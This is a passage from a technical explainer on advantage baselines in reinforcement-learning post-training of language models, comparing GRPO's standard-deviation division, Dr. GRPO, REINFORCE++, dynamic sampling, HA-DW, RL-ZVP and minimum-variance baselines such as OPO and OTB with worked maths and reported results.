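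Dividing by σ changes the update from $\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$ to $\sigma(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. In a large group, $\sigma^2$ is p(1−p), where p is the prompt's success rate, and $\nabla p$ already contains this factor. For a given $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$, both updates are largest at a success rate of 50%, but GRPO's divided update shrinks more slowly toward 0% and 100%, which gives very hard and very easy prompts more relative weight. A prompt with a 1% success rate gets 4% of the update of a prompt at 50% without the division, and 20% with it.

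These sources overstate two points. *What Broke & Why* says nearly decided groups receive larger advantages than evenly split ones, but after the division the root-mean-square advantage is 1 in every mixed group. Only the responses with the less common outcome get larger advantages in a nearly decided group. Bay and Yearick call σ the size of the update, which assumes that $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ has the same length for every prompt. That is true in a model with one parameter per prompt, but in a language model the length may vary, because a rare correct response may contain improbable tokens with unusually large log-probability gradients.

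With the same assumption, Bay and Yearick estimated the shift on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with public success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. In the large-group limit, the division raises the share of the total update going to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%, and lowers the share for problems between 40% and 60% from 22.8% to 17.5%. They then simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with one adjustable number, using groups of eight, a common size. The extreme prompts received 14.3% of the update without the division and 17.0% with it, about a quarter of the shift predicted for large groups.

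### Rewards with more than two values

With a checker, the standard deviation in a mixed group of eight cannot fall below 0.33. A reward model or a judge sets no such floor. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, give the example of one group with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with rewards 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The gaps in the first group are ten times as large, but so is its standard deviation (0.408 against 0.041). Both groups therefore receive the same advantages:

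| Rewards | Mean subtracted | Mean subtracted, then divided |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | −0.5, 0, +0.5 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | −0.05, 0, +0.05 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |

If the scores are accurate, the division discards the information that one choice matters much more than the other. If they are noisy, it also turns accidental differences into full-sized updates. Weng and colleagues measured the noise in their own reward, which combines rubric judgments, an overall grade from a language model and, where a prompt contains checkable instructions, the results of small test programs. They scored the same 16 responses to each of 100 prompts with such instructions ten times. A response's advantage changed sign between scorings 18.6% of the time without the test programs and 11.8% of the time with them. When all the responses are about equally good, the division gives these errors as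 much weight as real differences in quality, though it does not cause the sign changes.

Dividing by the spread is convenient because it makes the update independent of the reward's units. A reward model that scores from −10 to 10 can use the same learning rate as one that scores from 0 to 1. A fixed multiplier can do the same, but someone has to choose it for each kind of reward.

### Dr. GRPO: dropping the division

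*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a "difficulty bias" and proposes no longer dividing by the group's spread. The resulting method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), uses the reward minus the group mean as its advantage, which equals RLOO's advantage up to a constant factor.

Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length. The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses. A wrong response with an advantage of −1 therefore contributes −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 per token if it has 1,000. This weaker penalty per token can lead the policy to produce longer wrong responses. Among correct responses, the same division favours shorter ones. Dr. GRPO instead divides by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length.

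In the experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on MATH questions with rewards of 0 or 1. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and substantially shortened wrong answers on five test sets, while reasoning performance stayed about the same. Because the experiments removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation together, they provide little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. The results mostly concern response length, which the division by length explains directly.

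"Bias" also means different things in this debate. The difficulty bias is a departure from one objective, the average success rate, and is not an error to someone who wants the arcsine objective. Another bias is the difference between estimated and true advantages after a program discards all groups with identical rewards. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this second error without removing it.

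### REINFORCE++: dividing over the batch

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still divides by a standard deviation, but computes it over the whole training batch, typically 1,024 responses or more. The method has two versions. The plain version subtracts the batch mean, so it works even with a single response per prompt. But this baseline ignores the prompt's difficulty, so a correct answer to an easy question receives the same advantage as a correct answer to a hard one. The other version first subtracts the group mean and then divides by the batch standard deviation.

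When the baseline is the group mean, dividing by the batch standard deviation gives all prompts in a batch the same divisor, so their relative weights are the same as in Dr. GRPO. Only the step size differs, and it varies from batch to batch. Suppose that in seven out of eight groups all responses get the same reward, and in the rest the rewards are evenly split. The batch standard deviation is then 0.18, and the advantages in the split groups grow from ±0.5 to ±2.8.

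Hu and colleagues criticise the group standard deviation on several grounds, including that the advantage explodes when the rewards in a group are similar and σ approaches zero. The advantage stays bounded, because the numerator shrinks along with σ. No advantage in a group of G responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size, which is 2.65 for eight responses. The actual problem is that dividing by a small σ inflates trivial differences in reward. Normalising over a batch allows much larger advantages. If 1% of the responses in a batch are wrong and the program uses the batch mean, each wrong response has an advantage of about −10.

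Their other theoretical point is that the estimate is biased because the numerator and σ depend on the same rewards. With 0/1 rewards, this doesn't change the direction of a prompt's update and only produces the finite-group factors in the table above. With graded rewards, it can also change the direction. An exceptionally good response raises σ and so reduces its own advantage, as if high rewards had been compressed. Computing σ over a large batch mostly avoids this, because one response barely changes the batch's standard deviation.

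### The case for dividing by the group's spread

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the original formula as a way of choosing step sizes. In gradient ascent, the safe step size is inversely proportional to the objective's curvature, or how quickly its slope changes. They prove, for a simplified policy, that the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most a constant times p(1−p). The curvature is therefore small for prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves, and ordinary steps on those prompts are smaller than necessary.

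That bound holds only at the current policy, and a step moves the policy away from that point. Within a neighbourhood whose radius is proportional to the standard deviation σ, the proven curvature bound is also proportional to σ. Dividing by σ matches the step to this second bound, whereas the first bound alone would suggest dividing by the variance.

For a prompt with one adjustable logit and very large groups, climbing from a 1% to a 50% success rate takes about 2.7 times as long without the division. This comparison matches the learning rates so that both methods take the same step at 50%. In the simulation by Bay and Yearick, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 after 150 steps with the division and 0.88 without it. But the division at least doubles the update in every mixed group, so unless Bay and Yearick adjusted the learning rate,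 part of this gap comes from larger steps overall.

Ge and colleagues derive upper bounds on the convergence of the two methods that differ by a factor of 2.5 times the average standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO has the better bound when that average is below 0.4, which is the case if every prompt has a success rate below 20% or above 80%. Its bound would be worse if every prompt were at 50%. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct response per question and prompts whose updates do not interfere with each other, and a better upper bound does not guarantee faster training.

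Their experiments on the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH support a limited version of the claim. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by the group's standard deviation outperformed both no division and normalization over the batch. The gain appeared in the middle of training, when success rates differed most between prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the differences between the three methods were not statistically significant.

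### What the comparisons found

Hu and colleagues report the opposite ranking of group and batch. The table lists their main scores. "Batch" means plain REINFORCE++ except in the last row, where it means the version with a group mean.

| Task | Source of reward | GRPO | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (Arena-Hard) | Reward model trained on human preferences | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2024 | Checker | 18.96 | 21.04 |
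| AMC 2023 | Checker | 59.22 | 60.47 |
| MATH-500 | Checker | 73.00 | 72.00 |
| Logic puzzles | Checker | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics with Python tools | Checker | 22.58 | 24.10 |

Most of these gaps are small. AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, has 30 questions, so 2.08 points amount to less than one question. The clearest difference is on the logic puzzles, and it came from the harder ones, including some with more characters than the training puzzles had. None of the rows isolates the effect of the standard deviation, because the plain version changes the baseline too, and the version in the last row also changes the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

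Only the chat experiment here used human preferences. It trained Llama-3-8B against a reward model fitted to about 700,000 comparisons. The batch version tied with GRPO while sampling one response per prompt instead of four, which suggests that it is efficient. RLOO, also with four responses, scored 44.6, or 2.2 points below GRPO. Dividing by the spread may have helped GRPO, though the two methods usually also differ in their drift penalty.

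Hu and colleagues also trained on only the 30 questions of AIME 2024 and tested on AIME 2025. GRPO solved 95.0% of the training questions and 0.0% of the test questions on one attempt, compared with 71.0% and 2.5% for the batch version. They call GRPO's result catastrophic overfitting. With 16 attempts, the reported test scores are 0.4 for GRPO and 40.0 for the batch version. The 0.4 may be a fraction printed among percentages, since a score of 0.4% is hard to obtain from 30 questions. In that case, both methods scored 40%.

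Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, changing one component at a time in a common code base. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 mathematics problems of varying difficulty, using batches of 128 prompts with eight responses each, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. With the group mean as the baseline, dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave better accuracy curves than dividing by the group's, for both sizes of base model and on both easy and hard training data.

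Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. If they are right, a lower learning rate might have achieved some of the same benefit. Jian Hu co-wrote both their paper and the REINFORCE++ paper, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

In another test, they started from full batch normalization and removed only the division by the standard deviation. On easy problems, this made training more stable and improved accuracy. The policy soon answered nearly all of these problems correctly, so the batch's standard deviation became very small, and dividing by it gave the few remaining errors very large negative advantages. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied and removing the division made little difference.

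It is less surprising that these results disagree with those of Ge and colleagues given how little the group's standard deviation can vary when a checker marks each response right or wrong. With eight responses per prompt, it differs by a factor of at most 1.5 between groups that contain both right and wrong responses. Differences in model, data or learning rate can easily outweigh that.

Dividing by the standard deviation could matter more with graded rewards, but there is little evidence. Weng and colleagues multiply the mean-centred reward by 6 instead of dividing. They compared this with the standard formula in a diagnostic run, using a 7-billion-parameter policy and a reward from rubrics, a language-model judge and test programs. The two versions performed similarly at first, but the one without division later improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and on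 a test of instruction following. Multiplying by 6 is equivalent to dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.17 in every group, so the two versions may also have differed in overall step size. The result is consistent with the concern about near-ties, but one run is not enough to establish it.

### Published recipes

Recipes from 2025 and 2026 disagree on whether to divide by the group's standard deviation. Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO), a popular successor to GRPO, keeps this division but changes other parts of the method, such as the length division, which it replaces with an average over all tokens in the group. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default, with a reward of 1 only if the final answer matches exactly and appears in the required format. Weng and colleagues turned off division by the standard deviation for all their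 main runs on open-ended tasks, with policies of up to 30 billion parameters.

Batch normalization has support from larger experiments. Hu and colleagues cite ScaleRL, a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues that ran experiments on the scale of 16,000 GPU-hours and found batch normalization "slightly superior" to normalization within each group in both compute efficiency and final performance. Practice has changed somewhat more on the division by length. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven methods besides Dr. GRPO that omit it, including one from the Chinese developer Kimi.

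## Groups in which every response scores the same

When all responses to a prompt receive the same reward, the group mean equals that reward and every advantage is zero. (GRPO's formula would give 0/0, so programs add a small constant to the denominator.) The group has no effect on the policy, although generating it cost as much as any other. With 0/1 rewards, this happens when all G responses are correct or all are wrong, so a prompt with success rate p produces a zero-variance group with probability

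$$(1-p)^G+p^G.$$

The probability that all eight responses in a group score the same is under 1% at a success rate of 50%, 43% at 10% and 92% at 1%. Larger groups reduce this probability slowly. At a success rate of 1%, even 64 responses are all wrong 53% of the time.

Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick calculate from the success rates in the Big-Math collection that 44% of groups of eight would have zero variance, as would 17% of groups of 64. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and found that zero-variance groups made up roughly 30% to 99% of each batch. Generating responses took about half the time of a training step, so these groups waste considerable time. The problem arises mainly with automatic checkers, whose rewards often tie.

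### The claim of bias

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* argues that zero-variance groups also distort what the policy learns from the remaining, mixed groups. Its main theorem fixes a prompt and averages the group mean $\bar R$ over mixed groups only:

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar R\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{p-p^G}{1-(1-p)^G-p^G}.$$

Over all groups, the group mean averages $p$, so it is unbiased, as the paper states. All-wrong groups contribute nothing to that average and all-correct groups contribute $p^G$, so mixed groups contribute the remaining $p - p^G$. Dividing this by the probability of a mixed group gives the average group mean among mixed groups. That average is above $p$ when $p$ is below one half (the paper calls these prompts hard) and below $p$ when $p$ is above one half (easy prompts).

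With groups of eight responses and a success rate of 0.1, about 43% of groups contain no correct response, and practically none are all correct. The group mean therefore averages 0.1/0.57, or 0.176, in the mixed groups. The paper compares advantages in these groups with the reward minus the true success rate. By that standard, a correct response should get 0.9 but gets 0.79 on average, and a wrong response should get −0.1 but gets −0.17 on average. The paper concludes that the model learns too little from hard prompts and exploits easy ones too much.

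### Does it bias the update?

The theorem is right, but the conclusion about training does not follow from it. The average advantage of a correct response in a mixed group is

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-p^{G-1}}.$$

A group-mean baseline multiplies every advantage by the first fraction, 7/8, and 0.9 × 7/8 is 0.7875. Leaving out all-correct groups contributes only the denominator of the second fraction, which here differs from 1 by one part in ten million. A leave-one-out baseline would therefore remove nearly all of the shortfall.

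The selection does matter for wrong responses. About 48% of the wrong responses to this prompt are in all-wrong groups and get an advantage of zero, so only the other 52% are penalized.

| Response | Reward minus p | Group mean, all groups | Group mean, mixed groups | Leave-one-out, mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | −0.1 | −0.088 | −0.168 | −0.192 |

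This larger penalty does not tilt the update. Zero-variance groups add nothing to a mean-centred update, so the mixed groups already account for all of the expected gradient, which is (G−1)/G times $\nabla p$. Dividing by the probability of a mixed group gives the average update from one such group:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{1}{1-(1-p)^G-p^G}\cdot\frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla p.$$

The average gradient still points in the direction of $\nabla p$. In the example, a mixed group produces on average 1.54 times the true gradient, which makes up for the 43% of groups that produce no gradient. Over all groups, the average gradient is 7/8 of the true one for every prompt, hard or easy. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the weights of prompts, but for separate reasons.

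The paper's measurements do not show a systematic error either. The paper selected prompts that Qwen3-4B-Base had answered correctly exactly once in eight attempts, then sampled 128 responses to each. If a group mean of 1/8 were usually too high, most of these prompts should have had a success rate below 1/8. The rate was below 1/8 for 24 of 50 prompts from MATH and 15 of 50 from DAPO-Math-17k. The theorem applies to a prompt with a known success rate, but a training program has only the group's scores, and a prompt with a success rate above 1/8 can also produce one correct response in eight.

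The paper extends the theorem to continuous rewards, but only for programs that skip groups whose rewards all lie within some threshold of each other. This bias comes from skipping groups, so it does not arise in a program that trains on every group scored by a reward model.

### Discarding and replacing groups

Some programs replace zero-variance groups instead of just ignoring them. *DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, in which the program generates a group for each prompt in a batch, discards the all-correct and all-wrong groups, and samples more prompts until it has a fixed number of mixed groups.

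*Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) proves that dynamic sampling multiplies every prompt's expected contribution by the same number, one over the average chance of a mixed group. It therefore doesn't favour prompts with very high or very low success rates, even though their mixed groups produce a larger multiple of the true gradient. With groups of eight, the chance of a mixed group is 99% for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 7.7% for one with a 1% success rate. Relative to the prompt's average over all groups, a mixed group's update is 1.01 times as large for the first prompt and 12.9 times as large for the second. But the second prompt gets into the batch about a thirteenth as often, so the two effects cancel.

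If the program instead keeps resampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, each prompt is certain to enter the batch, and its weight is divided by its chance of producing a mixed group. This multiplies the weight by 12.9 for the prompt with a 1% success rate. For very hard prompts this chance is close to Gp, so the update becomes proportional to $\nabla p/p$, which is the gradient of $\log p$. Bay and Yearick's simulation of DAPO seems to have worked this way, since its extra sampling was concentrated on extreme prompts. It improved the hardest prompts faster than GRPO did but used 3.5 times as much sampling. This result may not carry over to DAPO's actual procedure.

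Multiplying every gradient by the same number has little effect under the AdamW optimizer, which divides each gradient by a running measure of its size. The benefit of dynamic sampling is lower noise, because every batch contains the full number of useful groups. *DAPO* reports that adding it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50, the largest gain among the five changes listed. The changes were cumulative and dynamic sampling was added last, so its effect alone could differ.

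Dynamic sampling requires generating more responses. In tests by Okonkwo and colleagues, it beat GRPO by an average of 1.6 to 1.7 points over six mathematics benchmarks after equal numbers of updates, but used 2.4 to 2.9 times as many responses. According to *DAPO*, the longest responses often determine the generation time, so extra groups need not slow training much. When Le and colleagues compared the methods with equal numbers of responses, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 35.1% over six benchmarks with dynamic sampling and 49.9% with GRPO. With equal numbers of updates instead, dynamic sampling reached 49.6%.

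*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling held back accuracy after about step 75. DAPO's filter keeps or discards whole groups, so it cannot remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones for comparison, as the paper suggests it may. The groups that dynamic sampling discards have no effect in GRPO either, so compared with GRPO it does not add the bias toward prompts of medium difficulty that *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) attributes to it. But dynamic sampling also does nothing to obtain a signal from prompts that the policy rarely solves. *Reinforce-Ada* gives those prompts more responses.

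Another option is to predict which prompts will produce mixed groups and sample only those. This does change the prompts' weights, since a skipped prompt gets no larger update later to compensate. Okonkwo and colleagues estimate each prompt's success rate from its history and choose prompts near a target difficulty. Their method beat dynamic sampling by 1.1 to 1.2 points with about half as many responses. *Prompt replay* (2026), which reuses prompts that recently gave a strong signal, sharply reduced zero-variance groups and sped up early learning but left final accuracy about the same.

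### HA-DW: removing bias or favouring hard prompts?

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* proposes a correction called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). The program keeps a running estimate C of the policy's overall accuracy, which it updates after each batch. It treats a group as hard if its mean is below C and as easy if its mean is above C. It then multiplies each advantage by

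$$\lambda\,e^{+|\bar R-C|}\quad\text{or}\quad\lambda\,e^{-|\bar R-C|}.$$

The plus sign applies to correct responses in hard groups and wrong responses in easy groups, and the minus sign applies to all others. The constant λ is the same for every response, and a value of 1.3 worked best. If C is 0.5 and one of eight responses is correct, the correct response's advantage rises from 0.875 to 1.66, and each wrong response's advantage goes from −0.125 to −0.11.

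The experiments trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on the MATH dataset with rewards from a checker. Adding HA-DW to GRPO, DAPO and GSPO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.9 points. The gain over GRPO was significant on all five benchmarks in five repeated runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, and most of it remained when both methods generated the same number of tokens. HA-DW evidently helps in this setting, but these results do not establish why. The program did not filter out zero-variance groups in any of the runs, including those labelled DAPO.

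With 0/1 rewards, HA-DW cannot correct the direction of a prompt's expected update. If the log-probability gradient of each possible response is weighted by that response's probability, the gradients of the correct responses sum to $\nabla p$ and those of the wrong ones sum to $-\nabla p$. Any rule that sets advantages from the number of correct responses in the group therefore gives an expected update of $\nabla p$ times a weight, where the weight is the difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses. HA-DW changes only this weight. The table shows the factor by which HA-DW multiplies it when applied to mean-centred advantages without division, with groups of eight and λ = 1.3.

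| Success rate | C = 0.5 | C = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.68 | 2.02 |
| 50% | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| 90% | 1.68 | 1.42 |

The constant λ accounts for a factor of 1.3 in every cell. The rest is extra weight for prompts whose success rate is far from the policy's average accuracy, which increasingly favours hard prompts as the policy improves and C rises. At a success rate of 10% and with C at 0.5, HA-DW raises the average advantage of a correct response from 0.79 to 1.39, overshooting the paper's own target of 0.9. The advantage of a wrong response in a mixed group stays near −0.16, against a target of −0.1.

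The paper's other experiments also suggest that the gains come from the new weights. Doubling the group to 16 responses cuts the error in the mean for the 10% prompt by about 70%, from 0.076 to 0.023. With plain GRPO, the larger groups raised average accuracy only from 46.5% to 47.0%, while HA-DW with eight responses reached 48.7%. Applying HA-DW only to hard prompts gave 48.2%, so most of the gain came from those prompts. Replacing C with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 gave about 48%. Accuracy ranged from 46.5% at λ = 0.5 to 48.7% at λ = 1.3, which is harder to explain because AdamW should largely cancel a constant multiplier.

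Other methods favour hard prompts without claiming to remove a bias. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) amplifies the advantages of correct responses to hard prompts within dynamic sampling. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives more weight to prompts for which few or none of the group's responses succeed, and finds that this particularly helps when training from scratch. The choice to favour hard prompts, like the choice to divide by the standard deviation, depends on which prompts the developer wants the policy to improve on.

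### Learning from unanimous results

When all eight responses in a group are correct, they indicate that the policy is good at that prompt. Subtracting the group mean removes this information because it compares the responses only with each other. A baseline pooled across prompts would give these responses a nonzero advantage.

RL-ZVP, the method from *No Prompt Left Behind*, instead sets the advantage directly. It leaves mixed groups to GRPO and assigns positive advantages to all-correct groups and negative ones to all-wrong groups. The size depends on the entropy $H_t$ of the policy's choice at each token t:

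$$A_t=\alpha H_t\ \text{(all correct)},\qquad A_t=-\alpha\big(\max_k H_k-H_t\big)\ \text{(all wrong)}.$$

In a correct response, tokens at which the policy was uncertain get the most credit, on the theory that the reasoning could have gone another way there. In a wrong response, such tokens get the smallest penalty, so that the policy can still explore different paths from those points.

A simpler version, with a constant advantage of +a for all-correct groups and −a for all-wrong ones, shows what this adds on average. By the same argument as for HA-DW, the expected extra update is

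$$a\,\big(p^{G-1}+(1-p)^{G-1}\big)\,\nabla p.$$

The extra update points in the right direction on average and mainly adds weight to very easy and very hard prompts, but it is noisy. An all-wrong group contains no correct answer to reinforce, and lowering the probability of eight wrong answers may mostly raise that of other wrong answers. If the policy almost never solves a prompt, $\nabla p$ is close to zero and nearly the entire update is noise. RL-ZVP's entropy weights also vary from token to token, so its expected update may not point exactly along $\nabla p$.

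In Le and colleagues' tests, RL-ZVP raised average accuracy over GRPO from 31.1% to 33.9% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 49.9% to 55.1% with an 8-billion-parameter model. It also beat dynamic sampling by 1.0 and 5.5 points at the same number of updates, although dynamic sampling used three to five times as many responses. Another group's paper, *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), added RL-ZVP to a GRPO pipeline with models of 0.8 and 2 billion parameters and found gains of only 0.1 to 0.3 points on text, image and video benchmarks. That pipeline also replayed earlier prompts, so the two comparisons differ in more than model size.

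Entropy may not be the best guide to which tokens deserve credit. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) instead uses a contrastive signal meant to estimate how likely each token is to be correct. When training used only zero-variance groups, this signal outperformed RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tries to prevent unanimous results. When a prompt stops producing mixed groups, the method adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls how random the policy's choices are, to get more varied responses. The paper reports gains on several mathematics benchmarks in both average accuracy and the accuracy of a majority vote among responses.

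## Baselines designed for lower variance

The group mean is an imperfect baseline because averaging the rewards of a few responses gives only a rough estimate of the policy's mean reward on a prompt, and even the exact mean usually leaves more noise in the gradient than necessary. Some researchers improve the estimate by also using rewards from other prompts or earlier training steps. Others weight the average so that responses with large gradients count for more.

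### The minimum-variance baseline

Write $s$ for the log-probability gradient of a response. With a baseline $b$, the response contributes $(R-b)\,s$ to the update. The variance of this contribution, added up over all the model's parameters, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\lVert s\rVert^2\big]-\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2.$$

The second term does not depend on $b$, because a valid baseline leaves the average update unchanged. Setting the derivative of the first term to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)\lVert s\rVert^2]=0$, and therefore

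$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\lVert s\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s\rVert^2\big]}.$$

This is an average reward in which each response counts in proportion to the squared length of its gradient. A badly centred advantage adds more noise when it multiplies a long gradient, so the best baseline lies closer to the rewards of responses with long gradients. Its distance from the plain mean is

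$$b^*-\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(R,\lVert s\rVert^2\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s\rVert^2\big]},$$

so the mean reward is the best baseline when reward and gradient length are uncorrelated.

They can be strongly correlated, because improbable responses tend to have long gradients. Take a policy with one logit for each of two responses, where the correct one has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10%, and the wrong one has a reward of 0. The squared gradient length is 1.62 for the correct response and 0.02 for the wrong one, which gives $b^*=0.9$, far from the mean reward of 0.1. With the mean as the baseline, the update to the correct response's logit is 0.81 after a success and 0.01 after a failure. With 0.9 it is 0.09 in both cases, which is exactly the true gradient. The mean reward removes only about a fifth of the variance that training without a baseline would have, while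 $b^*$ removes all of it. (Lower variance does not guarantee better learning, and in some simple problems the minimum-variance baseline does worse than others.)

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, measured how much a simple baseline helps when training a language model. They trained GPT-2 small toward a target distribution of texts, such as texts that all contain a given word, and found that subtracting a constant baseline lowered the gradient variance on both tasks they checked. With batches of 256 samples, the model trained with a baseline included the word in half of its texts after a million samples, while the model trained without one never reached half.

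$b^*$ is hard to use because it takes extra computation. It requires the norm of each response's own gradient, but training software normally computes one summed gradient for many responses. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) computes the actual norms, for a version of the formula that also accounts for importance ratios. Other methods replace the norms with a quantity that takes less computation.

### Response length as a stand-in: OPO

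Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, use the number of tokens. Their method, OPO, has the baseline

$$b=\frac{\sum_{j} l_j R_j}{\sum_{j} l_j},$$

where $l_j$ is the length of response $j$. The gradient of a response is the sum of its tokens' gradients. If those are at right angles to one another and equally long on average, the squared length of the sum is proportional to the number of tokens.

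The assumption that token gradients are orthogonal is fairly safe. The gradient of the next token's log-probability has mean zero under the policy, given the preceding text, so the inner products between different tokens' gradients cancel on average, though not necessarily when weighted by rewards. The assumption that the gradients have equal norms is weaker, because a token that the policy was almost certain to produce has almost no gradient. Response length is a good proxy for the squared gradient norm when long and short responses contain similar proportions of uncertain tokens.

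If a group has two correct responses of 100 tokens each and two wrong ones of 400 tokens each, the group's mean reward is 0.5, but the length-weighted baseline is 200/1,000, or 0.2.

| Responses | Reward | Advantage, group mean | Advantage, length-weighted | Advantage, length-weighted leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct, 100 tokens each | 1 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.89 |
| Two wrong, 400 tokens each | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.33 |

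The short correct responses now get advantages four times as large in absolute value as those of the long wrong ones. If squared gradient length is proportional to token count, the average squared size of a response's contribution falls by 36%. If the long responses were the correct ones, the baseline would be 0.8, and the advantages would be +0.2 for correct responses and −0.8 for wrong ones. In a mixed group with 0/1 rewards, the weighting never changes the sign of an advantage, but with graded rewards it can, because a middling reward may lie between the weighted and unweighted averages.

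OPO's baseline includes the response's own reward, as the group mean does, but here the effect is not a uniform rescaling. If $L$ is the total number of tokens in the group and $b_{-i}$ the length-weighted average of the other responses' rewards, then

$$R_i-b=\Big(1-\frac{l_i}{L}\Big)\big(R_i-b_{-i}\big).$$

The factor in front depends on the response's share of the tokens. In the example it is 0.9 for the short responses and 0.6 for the long ones, which explains the difference between the last two columns. OPO therefore weakens the updates from long responses more than those from short ones, and changing the learning rate cannot correct this. The expected update can point in a somewhat different direction from the policy gradient. The distortion shrinks as groups grow, but in a group of eight, the advantage of a response three times the average length is still only 62.5% of its leave-one-out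 value, compared with 87.5% for a response of average length. Leaving the response's own reward out of the baseline would remove the bias with no real drawback.

In their main test of the baseline, Hao and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on long worked solutions and trained it on mathematics problems with rewards from a checker. For both GRPO and OPO, they sampled eight responses per problem and used only on-policy data. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

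| Benchmark | GRPO, 1 attempt | OPO, 1 attempt | GRPO, most attempts | OPO, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (up to 8 attempts) | 95.10 | 95.26 | 98.16 | 98.52 |
| AIME 2024 (up to 16) | 67.96 | 68.50 | 83.33 | 84.00 |
| AIME 2025 (up to 16) | 50.21 | 50.00 | 81.33 | 85.33 |

OPO and GRPO score almost the same on a single attempt. The largest gap, 4 points on AIME 2025, is about one problem out of 30. Even these small differences are not clearly due to the length weighting, because GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation and OPO does not. That difference may also explain why OPO's policy drifted less from its starting point at similar entropy. A larger gain in the paper, about 2 points on each AIME test, came from comparing on-policy with off-policy GRPO and is unrelated to the baseline. Hao and colleagues inferred greater stability from scores, drift and entropy,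 but did not measure gradient variance.

### A baseline for every token

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, object that length is a poor guide to gradient size and that a single baseline per response is too coarse. Their method, OTB, gives each token position its own baseline. Let $W_t$ be the sum of the squared gradient lengths of a response's tokens up to position $t$, which they call its realized energy. When the reward arrives only at the end, the baseline at position $t$ is

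$$B_t=\frac{\sum_i R_i\,W_t^{(i)}}{\sum_i W_t^{(i)}}.$$

Suppose a correct response and a wrong one have energies of 10 and 30 at the hundredth token. The baseline at that token is 0.25, so the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25. If the energies grow to 60 and 40 by the five-hundredth token, the baseline there is 0.6 and the advantages are +0.4 and −0.6. Each response's reward is the same throughout, but the strength of its update changes from token to token.

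Computing a full gradient for each token would be far too expensive, so Li and colleagues use the gradient with respect to the logits, the scores that the network turns into token probabilities. Its squared length is

$$\hat w_t=1-2\pi(y_t)+\sum_v \pi(v)^2,$$

where $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability of the sampled token and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The model has already calculated these probabilities. If only two tokens are possible, sampling one with a probability of 99% gives 0.0002, and sampling one with a probability of 10% gives 1.62. One surprising token thus counts as much as about 8,000 near-certain ones. For the network's final layer, this quantity is nearly proportional to the true squared gradient length. For the layers below, the proportionality is an assumption.

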